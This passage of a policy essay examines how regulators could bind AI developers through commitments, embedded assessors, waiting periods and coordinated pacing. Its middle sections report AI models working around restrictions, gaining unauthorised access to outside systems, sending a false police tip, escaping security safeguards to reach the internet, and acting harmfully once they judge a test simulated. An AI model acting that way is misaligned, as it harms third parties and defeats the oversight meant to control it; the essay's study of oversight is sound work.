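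The Irish regulator got this result unusually quickly because it could ask a judge to stop the processing immediately, and X could comply by leaving out three months of data. But the undertaking did not settle whether X could train Grok on other public posts, and the regulator opened a wider inquiry into that question in April 2025.

The Italian competition authority, which also enforces consumer law, opened a case against the Chinese developer DeepSeek in June 2025. It said DeepSeek did not warn users clearly enough that its chatbot could produce false information. DeepSeek offered commitments, and the authority made them binding around the end of the year without finding an infringement. The company agreed to show warnings in Italian, including on the chat page, and to work on reducing false answers. It had to report its progress within 120 days, and the authority can fine it up to €10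 million if it breaks the commitments.

Anyone can check for the warning by opening the chatbot, just as anyone could check for Microsoft's browser choice screen. The promise to reduce false answers is harder to enforce because no developer can eliminate them, which the authority accepted. Both cases show that regulators can negotiate with AI developers under ordinary laws when those laws cover the problem. They provide little evidence about whether a company would accept an expensive restriction on a model's abilities.

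### Reaching a developer abroad

Most leading developers are American or Chinese, so a European or British regulator usually needs some connection between the company and its own territory.

| Authority | Connection it relies on | Where its hold is weakest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| European Commission | The developer offers the model in the EU | Models still in testing, and open weights that people have copied |
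| CMA | The company has entrenched market power in a UK digital activity | Safety problems unrelated to competition |
| UK government, under the new clause | An essential British service depends on the model | Risks unrelated to cyber security |
| Attorneys general of Delaware and California | OpenAI's charitable origins | Every other developer |
| California, under SB 53 | The developer is based or does business in the state | Chinese developers with no presence there |
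| Irish data protection regulator | The company has its European base in Ireland | Risks that do not involve personal data |
| Italian competition authority | The developer serves Italian consumers | Harm to people who are not users |

The European Commission applies the AI Act's rules to any company that places a model on the EU market, wherever it is established. Developers based outside the EU generally have to appoint a representative there, who can receive the Commission's letters. The Commission might still find it hard to collect a fine from a company with no offices or bank accounts in the EU. It would have more success stopping sales, at least of models that customers use over the internet.

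A developer can also stay out of a market. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers had delayed or withheld 11% of model launches in the EU and 7% in the UK, compared with the United States. The threat to leave is therefore real, but most models arrive on time. Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act, yet its rate was more than half the EU's, so the Act probably explains only part of the EU figure. Companies may also be reacting to data protection law or launching at home first.

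A regulator's leverage also depends on the size of its market. A developer that left the EU would lose about 450 million potential users, compared with fewer than 70 million if it left the UK. Britain would therefore have less leverage than the EU even if it copied the AI Act word for word.

DeepSeek has both resisted and cooperated with Italian regulators. In January 2025 it told Italy's data protection authority that it did not operate in the country and that European law did not apply to it. The authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data, and the app disappeared from Italian app stores. Later that year, DeepSeek negotiated binding terms with the competition authority. Complying required little more than warnings and a report. A demand to hold back a model would have given DeepSeek much more reason to insist that it did not operate in Italy.

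## Whether a monitor can see enough inside an AI developer

A legal right to demand documents is of limited use to a regulator that doesn't know what to ask for. The CMA usually knew what to ask Google for, because Google announced its plans well ahead and other companies tested the tools in their own businesses. If Google had quietly switched off cookies before the standstill ended, thousands of publishers and advertising companies would have noticed, probably within hours, and complained.

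An AI developer can train a model for months and use it internally before outsiders know it exists. If the developer skips a safety test, its rivals lose no money, and some may be skipping tests too. The public is at risk but has no way of finding out. Employees are the nearest equivalent to the publishers in Google's case because they can see what is happening, but they may lose their jobs if they speak up.

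A monitor at an AI developer therefore has to find problems without waiting for complaints. It would need to see:

- what kinds of behaviour the training rewards
- all the developer's test results, published or not
- records of what models do when staff use them
- whether the developer's systems for catching misbehaviour work
- what managers knew when they decided to go ahead

Some of the checks that ING, the monitoring trustee, made at Google had clear answers, such as whether a log showed someone in the advertising business opening a dataset. The equivalent record at an AI developer is a transcript, a step-by-step account of what a model did and the reasoning it wrote down. One run can last more than a day, and the reader has to judge what the model was trying to do.

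### What developers miss about their own models

On 9 October 2026 Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. It reported that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some that belonged to US government agencies. In most cases Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

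In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Anthropic took two months to detect and report it, a delay the police called "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The police had the tip the whole time, marked as spam, but they could hardly have known that an AI model had sent it.

Anthropic had overlooked a more serious incident earlier in the year. In July it disclosed three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Its search of about 141,000 transcripts had left out some that it should have covered, and it found a fourth incident, from January, only in August, while assembling transcripts for METR, the nonprofit evaluator. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million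 that looked suspicious, and found no other cases as serious.

In July, Anthropic said that Claude seemed to have attacked real targets because it mistook them for part of a simulation. After a closer look, the company concluded that the models had tended to disregard evidence that the targets were real, and that it should not have relied so heavily on what Claude said it believed. Anthropic's checks before launch had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe.

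Anthropic has probably searched harder than most developers, and a company that searches less will have fewer incidents to report. An assessor who starts from a company's own list of incidents will miss whatever the company missed. Reporting deadlines have a similar weakness if they run from the day the company discovers a problem. Anthropic found the January incident because it was preparing raw records for an outsider, which is a good reason to let assessors choose which records they see.

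### METR's staff at Anthropic

An embedded assessor is an outside evaluator with continuing access inside an AI developer. In September 2026, Amodei promised to admit such assessors to Anthropic and compared them to the supervisors who work inside some banks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that a team from METR had started. Anthropic said it could not publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help attackers or competitors, so it would let outsiders examine the information and publish their conclusions.

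According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the team's six members use company equipment and have about the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. METR can publish its findings without an Anthropic veto, but Anthropic can make it redact information in categories set in advance, and Anthropic decides what falls within them. Anthropic gives its other evaluators, SecureBio and Accenture, less access and more limited rights to publish.

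On 5 November, METR published its largest report so far from inside Anthropic, on how much AI is speeding up the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the work behind it. METR used the equivalent of two and a half full-time people for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic staff and examined internal figures on computing, headcount and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025.

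Readers cannot check most of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could share its main conclusions freely. It had also negotiated the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether they mattered, and it used this right to publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

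Byrne, the business committee's chair, asked Anthropic about the redactions on 27 November. A week later White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied that the company could not give the committee the unredacted report or the missing information because doing so could speed up other AI developers. White accepted that outsiders would find METR's work hard to verify and called this a trade-off that Anthropic was still assessing.

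The amount of redaction seems to depend on the question. Early in 2026, METR studied the risk that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might act against their developers' wishes. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models. The companies removed almost nothing else important to the conclusions from METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Research speed is a more valuable secret than most safety findings, but a government trying to slow development would badly want to know it.

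Even so, METR's access to the private version of an Anthropic document let it show something no outsider could have found, that the company's public statement, though not false, was the more reassuring description of a borderline number. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

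### OpenAI's narrower pilots

On 12 September 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to match Anthropic by giving outside evaluators the same access as an employee. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which specialise in testing AI models or studying how they work internally. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. The agreements also cover disputes, conversations with employees, conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods.

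Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project in OpenAI's offices. The project is mainly a check on the company's own tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking (scoring well on a task without doing what its designers wanted). Transluce's staff will examine how well the tests capture these behaviours.

Apollo Research's project is larger. According to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six people will spend four months investigating whether OpenAI's models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors. They will look at whether training encourages this, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens when OpenAI uses the models internally, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it.

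Apollo also insisted on the right to explain publicly the limits on its work. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that by 4 December Apollo was saying OpenAI had narrowed the project. As a result, Apollo might be unable to determine whether the models can act against users or whether safeguards would catch them if they did.

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the programme much more restrictive than the access Altman had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agreed, but praised the choice of assessors and pointed out that nobody was forcing OpenAI to admit them. Because the access was voluntary, nobody could hold Altman to his original promise either. The shortfall took two months to appear, and the only consequence for OpenAI so far has been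 criticism.

### Embedded assessors and the monitoring trustee

| | ING at Google | Assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who appoints the monitor | Google, with the CMA's approval | The developer, by agreement with the assessor |
| Who pays | Google | METR took no payment from Anthropic for its autumn assessment, only free use of AI models |
| Who receives the report | The CMA | The developer and the public |
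| What the company may withhold | The CMA could demand any document it needed for monitoring; the public saw little of ING's work | Anthropic can redact set categories of information; OpenAI can redact confidential information and request a delay |
| What follows an adverse finding | The CMA could go to court or reopen its case | The assessor can publish it, and the developer decides what to do |

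METR's funding is more independent than ING's was, and its reporting is more public. Google paid ING to check on it, whereas METR relies on donors. METR's *Updates* records that it raised around $71 million in funding commitments in the six months to August 2026. METR also publishes long reports under its own name, in which it can criticise Anthropic.

A monitor needs more than financial independence. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is not, because it is too close to the company, has too few staff and holds no authority that Anthropic cannot take away. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some AI company employees. Gyges argues that rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify it. The strongest objection is the lack of authority.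 METR has published criticism of Anthropic, which suggests that social ties have not stopped it from criticizing the company, but Anthropic could end the arrangement at any time without breaking any law.

METR has already made at least one clearly adverse finding. In a review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) concluded that the section on AI doing AI research did not support its own conclusion. Publicity was enough to get the document corrected: Anthropic prepared changes, and METR issued a second review to account for them. The next disagreement was harder to settle. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed one of the company's early warning thresholds. Anthropic itself decides what to do about that,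 whereas under the trustee model a regulator would decide.

The CMA could see business secrets that Google kept out of its published test results. An AI regulator could similarly receive an assessor's full report and let the developer redact only the public version. Anthropic says it worries that the information would help competitors, but a regulator with a legal duty of secrecy is not a competitor. The regulator would still have to protect the information from attackers. METR had two security incidents in 2026, though it believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive.

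### Whether the state could do the work

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) can make its own findings by testing models. Anthropic mentions an incident that AISI reported from its testing of Claude Mythos 5. But AISI cannot learn from testing a finished model how the developer trained it or what other models are doing inside the company. For that, AISI would need the kind of records METR gets, and the developer would have to agree to share them.

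METR's report on Anthropic, which took about 27 person-weeks, gives some idea of the staff a regulator would need. Equally deep answers to four questions at each of six developers, twice a year, would require 48 assessments and roughly 1,300 person-weeks, enough work for nearly 30 full-time people. AISI, with more than a hundred technical experts, could manage this if it gave up some other work. The EU's AI Office would have to use most of its 40 or so safety staff. Hiring skilled people would be difficult, but in Britain access looks like the bigger obstacle.

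The European Commission, by contrast, can already demand the same access as an employee when it evaluates a model. Hungary has proposed also placing EU safety teams inside developers. A resident team could follow a model through training and notice if a test was dropped from the schedule, whereas an evaluator who arrives for one model sees only what exists by then. But the most important offices are in the United States, where European officials would need the company's consent to enter. The Commission might get that consent by making it a term of a binding commitment.

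Resident inspectors would spend every day with a company's engineers, so they might come to see its decisions as the engineers do. They might also hope to work there one day. A regulator can rotate its staff and restrict their next jobs more easily than a small nonprofit can, if it pays well enough to keep them. Anthropic aims to have proposals by 15 December 2026 on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding and independence.

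### Measuring danger

Access is only useful if the assessor can interpret what it finds. Companies argued about whether the tests of Google's tools were realistic, but a 30% fall in publishers' revenue needed no interpretation.

After the summer's incidents, Anthropic built a simulated version of the worst one and tested several models in it. Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. But the newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that the situation was simulated, so the 30% figure may be a poor guide to what they would do to a real company. Anthropic found it difficult to know how concerning the results were.

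Ajeya Cotra, who works on investigations at METR, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that much of the debate about auditing is misdirected, because an auditor checks a claim against a standard and AI companies do not yet make claims about loss of control that are precise enough to check. There is no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control, and a model that scores well on existing tests may have learned in training how to pass them. Cotra wants outside investigators to focus on producing new evidence and publishing as much of it as they can, so that other scientists can judge both the company and the investigators. By that standard, the redactions in METR's November report are a serious loss.

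METR could only estimate the speed of research within a wide range, even though speed sounds easier to measure than danger. Bot Mutiny reports that METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. A commitment that took effect when research reached double speed would therefore lead to disputes that are hard to settle about whether research had reached it.

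A promise to keep the risk of losing control of a model "acceptably low" would today fail the CMA's test that a regulator can tell whether the terms are working. Promises to keep transcripts, run agreed tests, report incidents on time or wait the full 60 days would pass, because an assessor can check whether the developer did so. Meeting these duties doesn't guarantee safety, and Facebook's first privacy order showed that a company can satisfy an assessor's checklist while something goes badly wrong. But good records would at least let investigators work out afterwards what had happened.

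Supporters of embedded assessment reply that access and measurement improve with practice. METR did its first outside review of an Anthropic risk report only in October 2025. It has since reviewed several more, and people from METR have spent three weeks attacking the internal monitoring systems at Anthropic and later at OpenAI, finding new weaknesses both times. Anthropic has added tests based on the summer's incidents. Other monitors, including ING and Microsoft's technical committee, also needed time.

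The reply is convincing about technique but less so about access, because practice gives an assessor no power to insist on it. METR's autumn report on Anthropic was much more heavily redacted than its spring study of four companies. Anthropic has also said that monitoring becomes harder as models advance, so a method that worked in March may need replacing by October. Apollo's four months at OpenAI should end around March 2027, and its agreement lets it tell the public how much it was unable to see.

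## Whether commitments survive fast change and rivalry between developers

Google's commitments were due to last six years, with a report to the CMA every quarter. Those periods suited Google's plan to remove third-party cookies from Chrome, which it announced about two years ahead and then kept postponing, so a three-month-old report was rarely badly out of date.

AI models change faster. OpenAI had launched GPT-5.3-Codex by February 2026, and Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, published later that year, refers to GPT-5.6. If a developer releases a major model every three months, for example, a six-year agreement has to cover 24 models, and its negotiators could know something about only the first two or three.

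Quarterly reports would also arrive late. Suppose a developer finishes training a model on 5 January. On Google's schedule, the regulator would read about it in early April, after the developer's staff had been using the model for nearly three months, perhaps to build its successor. A better rule would require a report whenever the developer starts training a model or using it internally, which is when Amodei wants the law to require risk assessments.

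A long term with frequent reviews is a safer answer to the six-year problem than a shorter term, because the old commitments stay in force while the regulator and the company argue about new ones. With a shorter term, the regulator would need new leverage at every renewal, and a company that no longer feared the reserve power could let its commitments lapse.

Reviews help only if they can lead to changes. The CMA could not update Google's terms without Google's consent, and nine months of talks about the cookie prompt produced nothing. But Google had agreed in advance that the CMA could reopen its case if concerns remained unresolved at the end of the standstill. An AI agreement could list several events that would allow the regulator to reopen its case, such as a serious incident, a new training method or the first use of a model to do AI research.

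### Writing terms that outlast a plan

Once Google decided to keep third-party cookies, most of the important terms in its commitments applied to almost nothing. An agreement about a particular AI model would probably become obsolete even faster. If a developer promised not to launch "Model 7" before certain tests, it could cancel Model 7 and launch something similar under another name.

A term could instead describe what a model can do. It could cover, for example, any model that gives a beginner substantial help in making a biological weapon on an agreed test. Amodei's proposals work this way. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, summarises them as capability thresholds that would block the training or deployment of models whose safety and security had not improved to match their capabilities.

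Developers' own safety frameworks already use thresholds, and these can change. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* notes that developers may update their policies as they learn more about the risks. Google DeepMind's policy was on its third version when METR compared twelve of them. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define its fourth safety level by the time it reached the third. According to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, the company's May 2025 policy did not publicly define the fourth level, although Anthropic was already treating Claude Opus 4 as a third-level model. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and pointed to an October 2024 revision that had changed how the levels worked.

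Under a binding commitment, Anthropic would have needed the regulator's agreement to make that revision. But fixed thresholds become less useful as tests become too easy or developers learn how to pass them. The company could agree at the start to let the regulator replace a test that has stopped working with another that measures the same danger. The CMA never had this power over Google, and a developer would want limits on it, such as notice and a right of appeal.

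### What a standstill would hold still

While Google waited, cookies kept working and publishers kept earning money from them. The wait hurt nobody, except perhaps Chrome users who wanted more privacy.

When an AI developer holds back a launch, its competitors can launch similar models, and the developer may still be using the unreleased model internally. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September 2026 after an internal model got around security safeguards and reached the internet without permission. A standstill on launches would not have covered that model, because it was internal.

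Amodei proposes making developers wait "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially" before they use a significantly more capable model internally to improve later models. An agency could lengthen the wait substantially. The wait is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build their successors without human intervention or understanding. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes the passage in full.

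Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version for itself. It has also delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next generation of models.

| Wait | Length | What the company may not do | Purpose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google's standstill | 60 days, or up to 120 | Remove third-party cookies | Gives the CMA time to examine the plan and intervene |
| Amodei's proposed legal wait | Perhaps 60 to 90 days, or longer if an agency decides | Use a much more capable model to improve future ones | Slows AI's contribution to its own development |
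| Anthropic's own wait | 14 days | The same, for any model that advances the frontier | A first experiment with the legal wait |
| Anthropic's training delay | At least six weeks | Start pretraining its next generation | Better security and alignment |

The first two waits are similar in length, but Google's gave a regulator time to make a decision, whereas Amodei's would slow research even if nobody examined the model. Amodei's wait would not by itself delay a launch.

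It would also slow research by less than its length suggests, because staff could carry on with the previous model. Let *w* be the length of the wait and *s* the speed of research with the new model, as a multiple of its speed with the old one. Work that takes *w* days with the old model would take *w*/*s* days with the new one, so the delay is

*w* × (1 − 1/*s*).

If the new model would make research 50% faster, a 60-day wait sets research back 20 days, a 90-day wait 30 days, and Anthropic's 14-day wait less than five. If it would make research ten times faster, the 60-day wait sets research back 54 days. The wait therefore delays research most when a new model would speed it up enormously, which is the case that worries Amodei.

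Häggström, a mathematician who thinks developers should stop altogether, considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate. If loss of control over AI were six generations away, and no progress happened during the waits, they would delay it by 84 days. With the 50% figure, the delay would be only 28 days, and even six waits of 90 days would add up to only about six months. Amodei wrote in September of what developers could do with "an extra year or two", so his other proposals would have to provide the rest of that time.

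According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026), Amodei answers that even a limited delay keeps a new model from starting immediately on the next generation, and that Anthropic may lengthen the delay. Two weeks could be enough to notice an obvious fault in a model before it influences its successor, but it is a short time to find a subtle one.

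### Steps that nobody can reverse

A court order to repair a breach works only if repair is still possible. Microsoft could restore its browser choice screen. Google could have switched cookies back on within days, although some publishers might not have recovered from the lost income.

A developer that runs a model on its own computers can withdraw it. But once the developer publishes the weights, other people have copies that no court order will retrieve. Theft has the same effect, which is one reason Anthropic gave for its training delay.

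A fine doesn't undo an accident either. In September, Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a group of badly behaved AI agents might be able to take over the whole internet, and that the damage might reach hundreds of billions of dollars. If the damage came to $200 billion and the developer had a turnover of $10 billion, a fine of 5% of turnover would be $500 million, or 0.25% of the damage. The money would go to the government, not the victims.

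For steps like publishing weights, the regulator has to act beforehand, so it matters whether the developer may proceed if the regulator hasn't decided. Once Google's standstill ended, Google could have gone ahead unless the CMA took further action. An AI commitment could reverse this by barring the developer from publishing the weights of a model above a certain threshold until the regulator agrees in writing. An overcautious or understaffed regulator might then delay harmless models for months, which would hurt researchers who rely on open weights. That is a good reason to require such approval for only a few steps.

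### Two developers and one delay

Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The day before Amodei announced the delay, Google DeepMind had attributed a leap in its Gemini models to self-improvement.

An example with two developers, A and B, illustrates the difficulty. Each is considering a two-month delay for safety work. The table shows invented values for each outcome, with A's value first in each cell and B's second.

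| | B delays | B goes ahead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **A delays** | 10, 10 | 2, 8 |
| **A goes ahead** | 8, 2 | 6, 6 |

Developers A and B both do best if both delay, because they avoid accidents and neither falls behind. If B delays, A prefers to delay too (a payoff of 10 rather than 8). If B goes ahead, A prefers to go ahead (6 rather than 2). Each developer will therefore accept the delay only if it expects the other to do the same.

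Let *q* be A's estimate of the probability that B will delay. Delaying is worth 10*q* + 2(1 − *q*) to A, and going ahead is worth 8*q* + 6(1 − *q*). A does better by delaying only if *q* is at least two-thirds. If both companies want the delay but each is only 60% sure that the other will delay, both will go ahead.

Real developers have described their position in similar terms. A 2026 article in Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, quotes a leading developer as expecting to slow down or pause if others near the frontier "also did so in a verifiable manner". In July, senior employees of several AI companies signed a statement referring to "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development.

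If A and B gave matching commitments to one regulator, the regulator could make both take effect on the same day, once both had signed. It could also check that each was keeping its commitment. A would no longer have to guess what B intended. These measures would be almost enough in this example, because neither gains by cheating while the other complies.

Suppose instead that going ahead alone is worth 12, because the winner takes most of the market. A would then want to break its promise even if it were certain that B would keep to the delay, so reassurance no longer works and the regulator needs a penalty. The penalty has to be above 2 if the regulator is sure to catch a breach, and above 4 if it has an even chance of catching one. Nobody knows which version is closer to the truth, and developers' public statements are a poor guide, since a developer that planned to cheat would also say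 that it was willing to wait if others did.

The White House accord that six companies signed in September is the closest existing equivalent to matching promises, but it is voluntary, so a company that breaks it faces no set penalty.

Häggström rejects the reasoning behind the table, arguing that a company that believes it may be on track to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that, whatever its competitors do. In the example, Häggström would not give 6 to the outcome in which both go ahead. Some critics of the AI companies call this position SURA, for "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness", and people who worry about AI disagree about it. A regulator can leave that disagreement unsettled, assume that companies will act on their own estimates of the payoffs, and try to change those payoffs.

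### Whether competition law allows it

A joint delay by developers might be illegal. The US Sherman Act forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement to delay better products looks a lot like an agreement to limit output. British and EU law contain similar bans.

On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They argue that the companies coordinated a slowdown that would make subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They say the companies coordinated mainly on 12 September, when Amodei published his first essay on pacing and Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly supported it. The plaintiffs want to represent paying subscribers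 across the country.

The plaintiffs have to prove an agreement. Public praise for an essay is fairly weak evidence of one, especially since Anthropic later announced its delay without any guarantee that the others would follow. Messages in which the companies settled on dates would be much stronger evidence.

Amodei anticipated this problem in his September essay. He described some forms of coordination as "legally challenging" and asked the government to mediate talks between developers, or at least enable them, with a narrow antitrust waiver. Altman said that safety work did not need to wait for a waiver.

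Companies also asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. The administration called this "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both more safety regulation and an exemption. Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. Some senators supported the idea and tried to add an exemption to the annual defence bill, according to Gold (2026), *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*.

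For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts whether a coordinated slowdown should count as ordinary safety cooperation or needed special protection. Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. The Department of Justice and the FTC are already rewriting their guidelines on collaboration between competitors, last issued in 2000, according to the Chamber's *The Prompt* (2026). Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that several existing routes give developers more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

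Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, worries that fear of antitrust action may deter joint testing and information sharing that would clearly be useful. An earlier Lawfare article proposes official guidance that courts and agencies should judge good-faith safety research under the "rule of reason", which weighs a restraint's benefits against its harms, instead of treating it as automatically illegal.

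That would probably protect joint testing, but it might not protect a joint pause. In 1978 the US Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding. The society had argued that cheap work would endanger the public, but the court held that the rule of reason does not allow the argument that competition itself is harmful. Developers that agreed to a pause because racing is dangerous would be making a similar argument.

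#### Promises to a regulator instead of to each other

According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), the subscribers do not object to a company deciding on its own to slow down, or to companies asking the government for regulation. A commitment that each developer makes separately to a regulator resembles both. As a public authority, the regulator can publish the commitment and consult the people it affects, including subscribers.

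Groups of rivals have also given commitments to a single regulator before. The seven British housebuilders did so in 2025, although their promises were meant to increase competition between them.

Making each developer's commitment conditional on the other's solves the two-developer problem but could create a legal one. If Anthropic tells a regulator that it will wait 90 days provided OpenAI does, and OpenAI says the same about Anthropic, a court might see an agreement between the two companies, made through the regulator. The regulator could reduce this risk by drafting the terms itself, negotiating with each company separately and keeping their offers confidential. It could then set the common starting date in its own decision.

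In the United States even this might not be enough without a statute, because courts have ruled that encouragement from officials does not by itself excuse a cartel. A law that imposed the wait would avoid the problem, because the companies would not need to agree on anything. This is a stronger argument for legislation than the one the companies make in requesting an exemption, since an exemption would leave them to set the limits themselves.

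### Developers outside the bargain

A third developer can give A and B a reason to break their agreement. Suppose company C has signed nothing and wins customers from both while they delay, so that delaying together is worth 7 to each instead of 10. Going ahead while B delays is still worth 8 to A, so A now does better by going ahead, and the same is true for B.

For American companies, C is most likely to be a Chinese developer. According to Parekh, Amodei wrote in a November essay that their lead over China is rarely more than six to twelve months. If the legal wait delayed each generation of models by 20 to 30 days, as in the earlier example, and Chinese developers did not slow down at all, a six-month lead would be gone after six to nine generations.

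Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that the US lead over China is large enough to allow reasonable precautions and that the United States has other ways to hold China back. Amodei supports three bills in Congress to do this, including one on the security of AI chips. He also welcomed White House steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which is useful but falls far short of a shared limit on the pace of AI development.

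The lead may also shrink more slowly than the calculation implies. According to Just Security's article, Chinese developers keep up partly through distillation, training a model on the output of a better one. They can't distil an American model they can't access, so delaying its launch would slow them down too. A wait that applied only to internal research would slow them less directly, by delaying the next American model.

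Models with open weights are harder to oversee this way. When a Chinese developer publishes a model's weights, a company in Leeds can download them and run the model on its own computers. Even if a British regulator had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, it would have no commitment from the Chinese developer and might not know that the Leeds company exists.

Such an agreement could still be useful while open models lag behind. If the leading developers' models gain the most dangerous abilities some months before open models do, banks, hospitals and software companies have that long to prepare. A commitment could require a developer to tell a regulator as soon as a model crosses a threshold for cyberattacks, and to give defenders early access. This would reduce the damage from a developer outside the agreement without needing its consent. It would work better against cyberattacks, where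 defenders can repair software, than against biological weapons, where a few months' warning helps much less.

### Whether costly terms protect the leaders

When the administration talks of "moat-digging", it is raising the same worry as David Sacks, that safety rules protect the largest companies. Karpf pointed out in September that Anthropic had just made a profit for two quarters in a row and was beating OpenAI. A company in that position can pay for evaluators and secure data centres, and withstand delays, more easily than a newcomer can.

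Amodei told Fortune (2026) that Anthropic tries to make proposals that slow down frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage. Many of the rules it has supported exempt companies below a certain revenue or training spending, or apply only to the most advanced models. He accepted that AI tends to concentrate economic power because powerful models need so much computing, but he did not expect only one or a few companies to remain.

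The waiting period supports this reply up to a point. If a rule delays the leader by 30 days per generation and does not cover a company six months behind, the smaller company catches up a little each time, so a leader that wanted to keep competitors out could find a better way to do it.

The advantage disappears when the smaller company reaches the frontier. It would then face evaluators, waits and thresholds at once, and might decide to stay just below the point where these duties apply. Among companies already subject to them, an equal delay tends to preserve the current ranking, which benefits whoever is ahead when the delay starts. A regulator could phase in the duties for new arrivals and base evaluation fees on revenue.

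Before accepting the terms, an AI safety regulator could also ask a competition authority to examine them. The safety regulator would know a good deal about dangerous models but might not notice that a sensible-looking term had made it impossible for the only company likely to challenge the leaders to compete. The CMA similarly relied on the data protection regulator, because a plan that was good for competition could have been bad for privacy.
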